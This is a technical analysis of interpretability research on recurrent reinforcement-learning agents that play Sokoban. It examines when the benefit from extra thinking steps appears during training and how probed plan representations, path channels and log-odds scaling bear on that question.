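Selecting the best run adds a smaller problem. If FAR.AI chose it for a high solve rate at the final checkpoint, part of that rate may be luck. The gain is the solve rate with a pause minus the baseline rate without one, so a lucky baseline would make the final gain look too small. Luck that raises both rates equally would cancel out, so this may not matter much in practice.

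Another reason for caution is that FAR.AI's training was unstable, with what Taufeeque and colleagues describe as "large oscillations over time". Some of the movement in the learning curves must be sampling noise, because each point uses 1,024 randomly chosen levels, which gives a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points at solve rates between 50% and 77%. But noise that small wouldn't normally count as a large oscillation.

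The gain is the difference between the solve rates with and without thinking steps, so it is partly protected from these swings. If a bad stretch of training lowers both rates by three points, the gain stays the same. If it lowers the rate by three points without thinking steps but only one point with them, the gain rises by two points even though the network has got worse in both cases. A bump at a single checkpoint may therefore have nothing to do with learning to think. The steep rise and the long decline on medium levels are less likely to come from such swings, since each extends over many weight updates, although we can't tell from one run whether a slow drift is typical.

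Settling much of this should not require training anything new, because FAR.AI released the checkpoints of all five DRC(3,3) runs and all five DRC(1,1) runs. Someone could compute the gain for the other four runs of each network and check whether the curves have the same shape.

### How early does the gain appear?

Most of the gain from thinking steps has appeared by 70 million training steps, so the gain begins no later than that. This figure doesn't show whether it begins after 5 million training steps or after 50 million.

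Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely we can date the start of the gain from extra thinking steps. If the checkpoint at time $a$ has no detectable gain and the next one tested, at time $b$, has a clear gain, then the gain became detectable somewhere between $a$ and $b$. A plot joins the two points with a sloped line whether the network changed gradually or suddenly. With checkpoints 20 million training steps apart, for instance, a rise that took one million steps would look the same as one that took 20 million.

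The smallest detectable gain also depends on the number of levels. At the finished network's noise level, the full medium set is large enough to distinguish a gain of about 0.3 points from zero. Detecting a one-point gain takes only about 3,600 levels, each played once with thinking steps and once without. That is few enough levels to repeat the test at many early checkpoints, which would help more in dating the onset than playing more levels at a few widely spaced checkpoints.

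When extra thinking steps start to help also depends on how many the network is given. Two extra steps may start to help at an earlier checkpoint than eight do, so a search for the earliest gain should test several numbers of steps. Picking the best result biases the measured gain upward. One could avoid this by choosing the number of steps on half of the levels and measuring the gain on the other half.

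For DRC(3,3), the FAR.AI curve therefore shows that the gain is mostly in place by 70 million steps, or 3.5% of training, but not whether the network learns to play competently before the gain begins. If the gain begins at 5 million steps, the network would be learning to use extra computation while still learning the basics of the game. If it begins at 50 million, the network might first have become a competent player that doesn't benefit from extra computation.

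## Internal plans and the gain in the first 50 million steps

In the FAR.AI curve, most of the gain comes before 70 million training steps, but the curve doesn't show how the gain begins. Bush and colleagues studied this early period in their own training run, saving a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they counted how many more levels the agent solved with thinking steps and tried to read a plan from its activations. If plans start to form in the network just as it starts to benefit from thinking steps, planning is a natural explanation for the benefit.

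### Reading a plan from the activations

Each layer of the network holds a cell state with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would store its plan square by square in these numbers, and looked for two pieces of information about each square. The *agent approach direction* of a square is the direction from which the player will next step onto it. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either is NEVER if the player won't do this again before the level ends.

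These labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each level had ended. The labels also change during a level. If the player will cross a square from the left and later from above, the square's label is "left" until the first crossing and "up" after it.

A linear probe computes a score for each of the five labels,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers at one square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights for label $k$. The label with the highest score wins. The whole probe has 160 weights, and it uses the same ones on every square. It is too simple to solve Sokoban, so if it predicts the agent's route well, the network must already have done most of the work. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

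Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because around 80% of squares have the label NEVER for the player and around 90% for boxes. A probe that always answered NEVER would look good without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used macro F1. For each label, let $P_k$ be the share of the probe's $k$ answers that are right, and $R_k$ the share of true $k$ squares that it finds. Then

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}.$$

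The always-NEVER probe for boxes would score only about 0.19. Here are the scores for the finished network, averaged from the published results for the five labels:

| Information | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box push direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

When the control probe is also given the eight neighbouring squares, its scores rise to only 0.46 and 0.52. A single square of the network's state therefore contains much more information about the future than the corresponding patch of the board.

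The plan is more like a map marked with directions than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from a layer's entire state, but these did only a little better than their controls.

### What happens to the plan during a pause

To see what the extra ticks do, Bush and colleagues held the finished agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over the ticks for both kinds of arrow in all three layers. In their conference slides, they give this as the reason the agent benefits from thinking time.

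Some hand-built levels show how the plan changes. In one, for the first three ticks, the plan sends two boxes to the same target, even though one of the boxes can't reach any other target. Over the next two ticks, the arrows for the other box shift to a different target. In another level, the initial plan pushes a box down a short corridor, which would cut the player off from a second box. In later ticks, the network replaces this with a longer route that keeps the corridor open.

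In the FAR.AI replication, Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar improvement with a probe that reads all three layers at once. They also measured the plan's length by adding up the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes, and these chains grew during the pause.

F1 measures how well the plan matches the agent's later moves, whether those moves are good or bad, so it can rise without the plan getting better at solving the level. For example, a network could change a few arrows at random on each tick and then follow its final plan. F1 would rise steadily from tick 1 to tick 15 as the plan got closer to the final one, but the network wouldn't solve any more levels on average. The evidence that the finished network's plans do improve comes mainly from the higher solve rate and the corridor levels.

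### Editing the plan

A probe can also find information that the network stores but doesn't use. To test whether the arrows affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues changed them. They took the probe's weights for a label and added them to the 32 numbers at a chosen square,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which pushes the network's state towards that label.

They made these edits on levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the NEVER weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The choice was between paths for the player in 200 levels and between routes for a box in another 200.

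| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits to the player's path succeed surprisingly often, and their success rates vary widely between sets of random weights (standard deviations of 33 to 38 points). The clearest comparison is for boxes in layer 3, where edits using the probe weights succeed about twenty times as often as edits using random weights.

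These levels are simple, with one obvious choice. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary hard levels, using edits that change the state as little as possible while forcing the probe's answer. Editing a box arrow changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have led to an obvious dead end, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. For the player's arrows, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

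Differences between the levels probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two groups' results for the player's arrows. In the handmade levels, the player has to walk to a distant part of the board before it can push anything. In ordinary levels, the player is often pushing a box, and the box's route then determines where the player goes. FAR.AI's later work on path channels supports this explanation, since it found that the player's arrows affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing.

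The box arrows are the part of the plan that matters most for solving a level, and there is strong evidence that they steer the agent. But all these edits were made to fully trained networks.

### How each tick extends the plan

The probes show that the plan changes during a pause, but not how it changes. In the 2025 path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found much of the mechanism in the weights of the FAR.AI network. They inspected all 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will go right. They call these *path channels* and count 59 of them, including some for the player's moves and some that combine several directions.

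To check that the plan is in the path channels, the researchers set channels' stored values to zero and recomputed them from the previous observation alone, which removed anything carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing this to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

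The network builds a route in these channels roughly as follows:

1. The encoder recognises boxes and targets and activates path channels on or next to them. These are the ends of possible routes.
2. *Plan-extension kernels*, which are particular patterns in the 3×3 filters, copy the activation to the next square. Forward kernels extend a route away from a box, and backward kernels extend one away from a target.
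3. If a route can't continue straight, weaker kernels pass the activation to a channel for another direction, which makes a turn.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
5. Where short-term channels for different directions are active at the same square, they suppress one another until the strongest wins. The authors call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

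Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 8. The finished plan needs "right" arrows in columns 2 to 7. The encoder supplies the arrows in columns 2 and 7. One extension adds columns 3 and 6, and the next adds columns 4 and 5, which completes the route. Working from the box alone would take five extensions. Bush and colleagues had inferred this two-ended search from watching the arrows change.

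Long routes take time to plan, even when the network extends them from both ends. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw routes extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four moves. An agent that starts pushing immediately may therefore make an irreversible push before the relevant part of its plan exists. A pause gives the routes time to meet and the negative values time to travel back from a dead end.

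They also tested the erasing step. On 512 levels, they found moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength right after a neighbouring square had gone negative. They then made the negative value positive and ran the step again. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans but only 48.9% for channels that hold short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as deciding between competing directions.

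Four other FAR.AI networks, trained from different random seeds, have similar path channels and extension kernels, so the basic design is not specific to one training run.

### The checkpoint study

Bush and colleagues had 50 checkpoints from the first fifth of their training run. They trained new probes for each one because the labels depend on the agent's behavior, which changes during training. Each checkpoint played 1,000 levels to provide training data for its probes and 500 to test them. The researchers then gave each checkpoint five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels and counted the extra levels it solved.

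They report three results:

- The network develops most of its ability to represent both kinds of arrow early. At 50 million steps, the probes still score somewhat lower than on the finished network, so the arrows keep becoming slightly more readable after that.
- The network's plans also start to improve during a pause early in training. The measure here is the macro F1 at the 15th tick minus the macro F1 at the first.
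- Checkpoints with more readable plans solve more extra levels with thinking steps, and so do checkpoints whose plans improve more during the pause. The link with readable plans holds in all three layers.

They conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra time only once its plan representations are sufficiently formed. This is plausible given how the finished network works, since a network without a plan has nothing to extend during a pause. But the checkpoint results support the conclusion much less than the word "correlation" might suggest.

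### What the correlation is worth

When a network is learning successfully, almost everything about it improves together, including its solve rate and its value estimates. Any two of these are therefore almost guaranteed to correlate strongly across checkpoints.

For illustration, suppose the macro F1 rises in a straight line over the 50 checkpoints, with almost no noise. Suppose the number of extra levels solved also rises in a straight line, from zero to 5% of the medium levels. With 1,000 levels, the sampling error of a gain that size is about 0.8 percentage points. The trend in the gain has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.44$ points, so the expected correlation is about

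$$\frac{1.44}{\sqrt{1.44^2 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.87.$$

The two quantities would correlate this strongly even if neither had any effect on the other.

A better test would be to check whether the gain jumps when the plans do. But in this example, the gain grows by only 0.1 points between neighbouring checkpoints, while the noise in the difference is about 1.1 points (if the errors are independent). Using all 50,000 held-out medium levels would reduce the noise to about 0.16 points. That is still too much to compare neighbouring checkpoints, but low enough to compare checkpoints ten million steps apart, where the expected change is a full point.

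Another problem is that the researchers' appendix describes a gross gain, which doesn't subtract the levels lost by pausing. It can grow with the agent's skill even if the pause is useless. If a pause only reshuffled the outcomes of a fifth of the levels randomly, without changing the solve rate, an agent that solves 10% of levels would gain 1.8% of them and lose the same number. One that solves 40% would gain and lose 4.8%. The gross gain would more than double, but the net gain would be zero both times. The finished FAR.AI network has a clear net gain, but that doesn't settle how much of the gain was real at an early checkpoint of another network.

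Macro F1 has a similar weakness. Early in training, an agent may wander until time runs out, and wandering is hard to predict. The probes could score badly partly because the agent doesn't stick to a plan, even if the network represents one. As the agent becomes more competent, its behaviour becomes more predictable and the score rises.

Other networks show that a readable plan isn't enough to produce a gain. Taufeeque and colleagues could read box directions from their ResNet with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), though on different sets of levels. The ResNet has no memory, so showing it the same board again cannot change its plan. Even plans that improve during a pause may produce only a small gain. Bush and colleagues found improving plans in both DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) after 100 million steps of training. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved an extra 5.3% of medium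 levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only an extra 0.8%.

The improvement during the pause is still a better measure than the plan's readability, since it concerns the same extra ticks that produce the gain. It would be more convincing if it overlapped less with the gain. If a pause changes the agent's course in any way, the plan at the last tick will tend to match the agent's later moves better than the plan at the first tick, and the outcomes of some levels will change too. Both measures then go up, whether or not the new course is better. One way to avoid this would be to score the plans by whether they would solve the level rather than whether the agent follows them.

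The interventions add causal evidence to the correlation. In the finished network, changing the arrows changes the agent's moves, and on the cutoff levels, writing in a single arrow can replace the extra thinking time entirely. The same kinds of arrows were already present earlier in training, so it seems unlikely that the gain had a completely different source then. But this is an inference from the finished network. Letting an early checkpoint pause while holding its arrows fixed would test it directly. If the gain comes from planning, it should mostly disappear under those conditions.

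### Dating the start

Bush and colleagues' study doesn't show which checkpoint was the first to benefit from extra thinking steps, even though its checkpoints are only a million training steps apart. They plot the probe scores against training time, but they plot the gain only against the probe scores, with one point per checkpoint and no label for when in training it was saved. Points with similar scores could come from checkpoints many millions of training steps apart, especially after the scores start to level off. The study therefore places the rise of the gain only in roughly the same early period as the rise of the plans.

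The path-channels paper does give a date, though for part of the planning mechanism and not for the gain. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the winner-takes-all weights through the FAR.AI run. They measured the average weight $s$ from each direction's channels to themselves and the average weight $c$ to channels for other directions, and combined them into

$$W = \frac{s-c}{|s|+|c|}.$$

For the first 10 million steps, both weights were close to zero and $W$ was about −1. Between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, $s$ became positive, $c$ became negative, and $W$ reached +1.

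The switch may have been more gradual than it looks. $W$ equals +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, however small they are. With $s = 0.001$ and $c = -0.001$, $W$ would be at its maximum even though the mechanism would hardly do anything. The switch at 19 million steps therefore shows only that the weights had the right signs. They kept growing after that, and the paper doesn't establish when they became strong enough to affect play.

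Even so, this fits the FAR.AI gain curve and suggests looking for the start of the gain between about 5 and 30 million steps. Running the thinking-step test on the FAR.AI checkpoints from that range would show whether the gain begins before, during or after the change in the weights. The timing doesn't apply to the run of Bush and colleagues, which used different training settings.

### Having a plan and searching among plans

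Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They define a search as a process that generates several plans, which may be partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network could have a plan, and even improve it with time, without comparing alternatives in this way.

The researchers conclude, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense. They looked for a place where the network stores a value for each candidate plan and didn't find one. A probe on a layer's whole state explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's overall estimate of future reward. But that estimate largely depends on how many more moves the level will take, and the researchers think the probe was just counting the squares on the player's route. Probes on single squares did worse, and their readings showed no pattern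 that looked like values of different plans.

Confidence is low because failing to find something with a linear probe is weak evidence that it isn't there. Bush and colleagues interpret similar behaviour as search. They point to plans that change when a route turns out to be blocked, or when two boxes are heading for the same target. They also added walls in the middle of five levels, and each time the plan changed to go round the new wall. But when they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five levels. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

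In later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the disagreement at single squares. They built a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first, then the winner-takes-all mechanism removed one. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent alternative routes at once and choose between them, which the earlier study had not found.

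The network seems to choose the route that connects first or most strongly, rather than comparing how good the complete routes are. In another experiment, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes to a target into the network's starting state, one of which would be 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. Choosing this way normally favours short routes, because they take fewer ticks to build.

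Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the path channels act somewhat like a value function, since they carry positive signals from targets and negative ones from obstacles, and they call the network a mesa-optimizer. Whether this is search depends on whether an arrow's strength counts as a prediction of how well a route will turn out. The long-route experiment suggests that it is a rather poor prediction, since it doesn't account for the extra moves. It is safer to say that the network builds a plan from both ends, with local competition between routes, than that it compares several complete plans.

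Either process would benefit from more ticks, so a gain that appears during training is a reason to look for a plan that develops over time. It can't show that the network has started to search among plans.

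## Whether the gain tracks overall skill

The gain from thinking steps appears while the network is learning to play Sokoban. The gain and overall skill rise together early in training but later diverge on medium levels, so ordinary solve rate may not be enough to choose checkpoints without also testing thinking steps. Some of this divergence may come from measuring the gain in percentage points.

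### Skill at four checkpoints

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give baseline solve rates at four points in training for their DRC(3,3) and for the ResNet they trained as a comparison:

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
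| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

The DRC's solve rate on medium levels started near zero and rose by almost 48 points in the first 100 million steps of training. Most of the gain from thinking steps came in the same period. Over the rest of training, the solve rate rose by another 28.7 points, but the gain on medium levels peaked around 200 million steps and then slowly fell.

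The correlation between gain and skill therefore depends on which checkpoints are included. Bush and colleagues studied checkpoints only up to 50 million steps, a period that would fall entirely within the rising phase of the FAR.AI run.

Late in training, the solve rate on medium levels is a much better measure of skill than the solve rate on unfiltered levels. At 100 million steps, the DRC had nearly finished learning the unfiltered levels, but its solve rate on medium levels was less than two thirds of its final value. The unfiltered test has only 1,000 levels, so the difference between 99.2% and 99.3% is a single level. The medium solve rate rose by 6.2 percentage points over the same billion steps.

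### The trouble with percentage points

On an ordinary mixed set of levels, the gain from a pause should be close to zero for the weakest and strongest agents and larger for those in between. An agent that solves 99.3% of levels can gain at most 0.7 percentage points. An agent that solves none usually can't play yet, so a pause won't help it. On the hand-built cutoff levels, however, the finished agent of Bush and colleagues solved none without a pause and most with one.

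A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose we can rank levels by difficulty, and an agent with ability $a$ solves every level whose difficulty is below $a$. Let $F(a)$ be the fraction of levels it solves. If a pause raises its ability by a fixed amount $\delta$, the gain is

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) \approx \delta f(a),$$

where $f(a)$ is the density of levels at difficulty $a$. The gain depends on how many levels lie just beyond the agent's reach. As the agent improves, it moves from a region with few such levels through a crowded middle and out the other side. The gain rises and falls on the way, even though the pause always helps by the same $\delta$.

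To get numbers, we need a shape for $F$. The usual choice is the logistic curve, $F(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Ability is then the *log-odds* of the solve rate $p$,

$$a = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fully trained DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels without extra thinking steps, or about 3.27 levels for each one it failed. With six thinking steps, it solved 81.3%, or about 4.35 per failure. The extra steps multiplied the odds of solving a level by 1.33, a shift of 0.28 in log-odds.

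Now apply the same shift at an earlier checkpoint. At 100 million steps, the baseline was 47.9%, so the odds were 0.92. Multiplying by 1.33 gives 1.22, which corresponds to a solve rate of 55.0% and a gain of 7.1 points. Here are the results for all four checkpoints, and for the finished network on hard levels:

| Levels and checkpoint | Baseline | Gain from a shift of 0.28, in points | Gain as a share of failed levels |
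|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 100 million steps | 47.9% | 7.1 | 13.6% |
| Medium, 500 million steps | 66.6% | 6.0 | 17.9% |
| Medium, 1 billion steps | 70.4% | 5.6 | 18.8% |
| Medium, 2 billion steps | 76.6% | 4.7 (measured) | 20.1% |
| Hard, 2 billion steps | 42.8% | 7.0 | 12.3% |

The papers do not make this calculation. Only the baselines and the 4.7-point gain are measured, and the other gains assume that the pause always raised the log-odds by the same amount. Under that assumption, the gain on medium levels would fall by 2.4 points between 100 million and two billion steps, even though the benefit in log-odds stayed constant.

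On hard levels, it would look like a rise. With a baseline of 10%, the shift gives a gain of 2.9 points. This grows to 4.9 points at a baseline of 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 7.0 at the final 42.8%. If $m$ is the factor by which the odds grow, the gain is largest at a baseline of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{m}},$$

where the solve rates with and without the pause are equally far from 50%. For $m = 1.33$, that is a baseline of about 46%. The network passed this point on medium levels shortly before 100 million steps and never reached it on hard levels.

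### Comparison with the published curve

A constant shift would produce the general shape of both FAR.AI gain curves, in which the gain declines on medium levels but not on hard levels.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues instead suggest that training reinforces the planning effect for harder levels and discourages it for easier ones. They may be right, but the opposite directions of the two curves are weak evidence for this, because a network whose ability to use a pause never changed would also produce them. The same caution applies to other explanations of the decline, such as the network learning to pace when it needs time. We should check whether the benefit shrank by more than the scale alone would explain before asking what caused it to shrink.

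Under a constant shift, the gain on medium levels would peak just before 100 million steps, but the published curve peaks at about 200 million. The mismatch is minor because the predicted curve is nearly flat at the top, changing by only 0.2 points between baselines of 40% and 55%. If the real gain grew slightly between 100 and 200 million steps, the pause probably became a little more useful over that period.

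The height of the curve is a better test than its shape. Suppose the measured gain at 100 million steps was 6.0 points. This would be a shift of 0.24, so the pause became *more* useful by the end of training, even though the gain fell to 4.7 points. If the gain was 8.5 points, the shift was 0.34, and the network really did come to benefit less. At the noise level of the finished network, the standard error of the shift is only about 0.01 on the 50,000 medium levels, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Someone with the plotted solve rates could make the conversion in a few minutes. (The published curve uses eight thinking steps rather than six, so its final shift is slightly below 0.28, and the predictions should come down a little to match.)

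A constant shift in log-odds could also explain much of the early rise, which makes it harder to say when the network learned to use extra thinking steps. If a checkpoint solves only 2% of medium levels, a shift of 0.28 would raise that by about 0.6 percentage points. On 1,000 levels, that gain could easily be chance, and a researcher might conclude that the ability had not yet appeared. It would be better to test each checkpoint on levels where its baseline is near 50%: unfiltered levels for the earliest checkpoints, medium levels for those around 100 million steps, and hard levels near the end.

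### Gain as a share of failures

We can also measure the gain as a share of the levels an agent fails without extra thinking steps. For the finished network, the net gain is 20% of those levels. This measure accounts for the falling number of failures as the network improves. But if the share were always 20%, the gain would be 10.5 points at 100 million steps of training, and an untrained network that failed every level would gain 20 points, when extra steps should barely help it. The share must therefore have risen from around zero at some stage.

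In the constant-shift example, the same solve rates give a gain that falls in points, stays the same in log-odds and rises as a share of failures. Points are the right measure of how many extra levels a pause will solve. The share of failures is more useful for estimating how often a failure is due to lack of time. Ideally it should be calculated from the gross gain, since levels lost to the pause don't help measure this. To find out whether the network has become better or worse at using a pause, we need a scale on which a step of a given size means roughly the same thing however skilled the network is.

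We can use the baseline solve rates to check whether log-odds is such a scale. Medium levels are harder than unfiltered ones by some fixed amount, whichever network plays them. Across the eight checkpoints in the first table, the gap between the two sets ranges from 23 to 69 points, but only from 3.0 to 4.0 in log-odds. The two largest log-odds gaps have standard errors of 0.35 to 0.4 because they come from the DRC's last two checkpoints, which failed only seven or eight unfiltered levels. Over a wide range of skill, a fixed difference in difficulty looks much more constant in log-odds than in points.

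This supports the scale but doesn't prove that a pause acts like a fixed increase in ability. In the simple model, a pause could never make an agent fail a level it would otherwise solve, but the real network lost 2.23% of medium levels this way. A single ranking by difficulty also ignores that some levels probably need a longer search and others better rules of thumb.

The gain from thinking steps can also be compared with the gain from more training. Between one and two billion training steps, when the learning rate was already low, the DRC's baseline on medium levels rose by 0.32 in log-odds, only slightly more than the 0.28 from six thinking steps. At 100 million training steps, the same 0.28 gain would have raised the solve rate to only 55%, well short of the 66.6% that the network reached at 500 million without extra thinking steps.

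### Skilled networks that cannot gain

These networks rank differently by skill than by gain from extra thinking steps. The ResNet solves 97.9% of unfiltered levels and 59.4% of medium levels by the end of training, but its gain is exactly zero because it has no memory. DRC(1,1) is less skilled than the ResNet but gains about as much as DRC(3,3).

The ResNet's gain is zero because of its design, regardless of what it has learned. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a 24-block ResNet of their own, where plans develop from layer to layer within a single move. Such a network may also need more computation on difficult levels, but a pause cannot provide it.

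The two DRC networks gain a similar number of percentage points, but the pause probably helps DRC(1,1) less. Because DRC(1,1) is weaker than the ResNet, it should solve fewer than 59.4% of medium levels. If it solved 50%, a gain of 4.7 points would be a shift of 0.19 in log-odds, compared with 0.28 for DRC(3,3). Its gain in points would still be similar because more of the medium levels would be just beyond its reach.

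DRC(1,1) also makes worse plans than DRC(3,3). Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to read future box movements from DRC(1,1) and got an F1 score of 72.3%, well below the score for DRC(3,3). The probe was better at predicting near-future moves than distant ones. The plans still grew longer and more accurate during a pause, so a network with limited planning ability can still make use of extra time.

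When a DRC and a ResNet are equally good on unfiltered levels, they are about equally good on harder ones, even though the DRC can benefit from extra thinking time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted the solve rates of many checkpoints on easier levels against their solve rates on harder ones, without thinking steps. The DRC(3,3) and ResNet checkpoints fell on practically the same curve, with DRC(1,1) perhaps a slight exception. The finished DRC is further along the curve, solving 42.8% of hard levels compared with 26.2% for the ResNet.

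The published results include two DRC-ResNet pairs with equal solve rates on unfiltered levels. The DRC at 100 million steps and the ResNet at one billion both solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and they solve 47.9% and 50.0% of medium levels. The DRC at 500 million steps and the ResNet at two billion both solve 97.9% of unfiltered levels, and they solve 66.6% and 59.4% of medium levels. The 7-point gap in the second pair is not strong evidence that the two networks follow separate curves of medium against unfiltered solve rate. With only 1,000 unfiltered levels, the true rates behind the two 97.9% figures could differ by more than half a point, and the curve is so steep there that an error of that size corresponds to about 5 points on medium levels.

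The single curve suggests that the DRC's ability to use a pause is not a separate skill that shows up on harder levels during normal play. It is unclear whether a pause moves the DRC further along the same curve or off it. With six thinking steps, it solves 81.3% of medium levels, but a shift of 0.28 on unfiltered levels would raise its solve rate by less than 0.2 points, or one or two levels in a test of 1,000. Guez and colleagues list 100,000 held-out unfiltered levels, which would be enough to measure this change.

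### A recurrent network with no measured gain

The fully connected LSTM that Guez and colleagues tested is more informative than the ResNet because it has a memory and could have gained from a pause. The log-odds scale can be used to estimate roughly how far low skill could explain why it didn't improve. If the usual gap between unfiltered and medium levels holds for the larger LSTM(3,3), which solved 74% of unfiltered levels, it would solve roughly 10% of medium levels. A log-odds shift of 0.28 would then add nearly 3 percentage points, which a test on 5,000 levels should detect. But the pause test used the smaller LSTM(1,1). If that network solved only 3% of medium levels, the same shift would add less than one percentage point.

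A fairer comparison would match the two designs for skill. DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered levels after 20 million steps, more than LSTM(3,3) solved after a billion. Guez and colleagues could have compared the finished LSTM(3,3) with a DRC(3,3) checkpoint from slightly before 20 million steps. If only the DRC gained from a pause, skill could not be the reason.

### Networks with different numbers of ticks

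Bush and colleagues' DRC(9,1) agent gained more on medium levels than their DRC(1,9) agent (5.3 points versus 0.8) and was also more skilled, solving 94.2% of unfiltered levels versus 84.9%.

Here the more skilled agent gains more, as it would if gain simply followed skill. The scale can explain part of the difference. On the FAR.AI curve, unfiltered solve rates of 84.9% and 94.2% correspond to medium rates of very roughly 15% and 45%, so a shift of 0.28 would give the two agents gains of about 4 and 7 points. Both reported gains are smaller, and DRC(1,9) falls further short. These estimates are rough because they apply a relationship from one group's networks to another's, but low skill probably isn't the only reason DRC(1,9) gains so little.

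Another possible reason is that the agents have done different amounts of useful computation by their first move. Bush and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) takes more moves to form a plan than DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3). Each of its layers updates only once per move, so it starts playing with a less complete plan and has more to gain from extra thinking steps. DRC(1,9) has already run its single layer nine times, so it may have improved its plan about as much as that layer can, even if the plan is still poor.

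DRC(1,1) fits this explanation. It has the same number of weights as DRC(1,9) but runs its single layer once before its first move, and it gains several points from a pause. The difference in gain could also come from training, because FAR.AI trained DRC(1,1) for two billion steps and Bush and colleagues trained DRC(1,9) for 100 million. Training both for the same number of steps with the same settings would show whether the extra ticks per move remove the gain.

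Guez and colleagues found a similar ranking for skill. Repeating one layer nine times worked less well than the other arrangements. Stacking nine layers, as in DRC(9,1), learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as DRC(3,3). When they trained on medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), reaching 94% against 91.5% after a billion training steps. They did not report how the gain from thinking steps differs between the two agents.

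### Carrying memory between moves

A recurrent network can get more computation before an important push without pausing, because it can keep working on its plan while it walks to the first box. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training ConvLSTM networks that either carried their memory from move to move or reset it at every move. The paper did not test thinking steps.

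Their networks run through their layers once per move, with no extra ticks. The researchers varied the number of layers while keeping the computation per move about the same, so a network with fewer layers had wider ones or more of them side by side. Each network trained for 50 million environment steps and then played 1,000 unfiltered test levels. For each number of layers, the researchers chose the version with the best training return and averaged its solve rate over three random seeds. Here are the results for their smallest and largest computing budgets:

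| Layers | Small budget, memory carried | Small budget, memory reset | Large budget, memory carried | Large budget, memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

The whole board is visible at every move in Sokoban, so a network doesn't need memory to track hidden information. The large advantage of carried memory suggests that the networks use it to continue earlier computation. A thinking step also lets them do this, but it adds computation without using a move.

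The value of memory depends heavily on how much a network can do within one move. With the large budget, carrying memory adds 92 points for one layer, 20 for four layers and 4 for eight. With 16 layers, the network that resets its memory does better. The order is the same in log-odds, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't explain it. The four-layer network is the most skilled, but it benefits much less from memory than the one-layer network.

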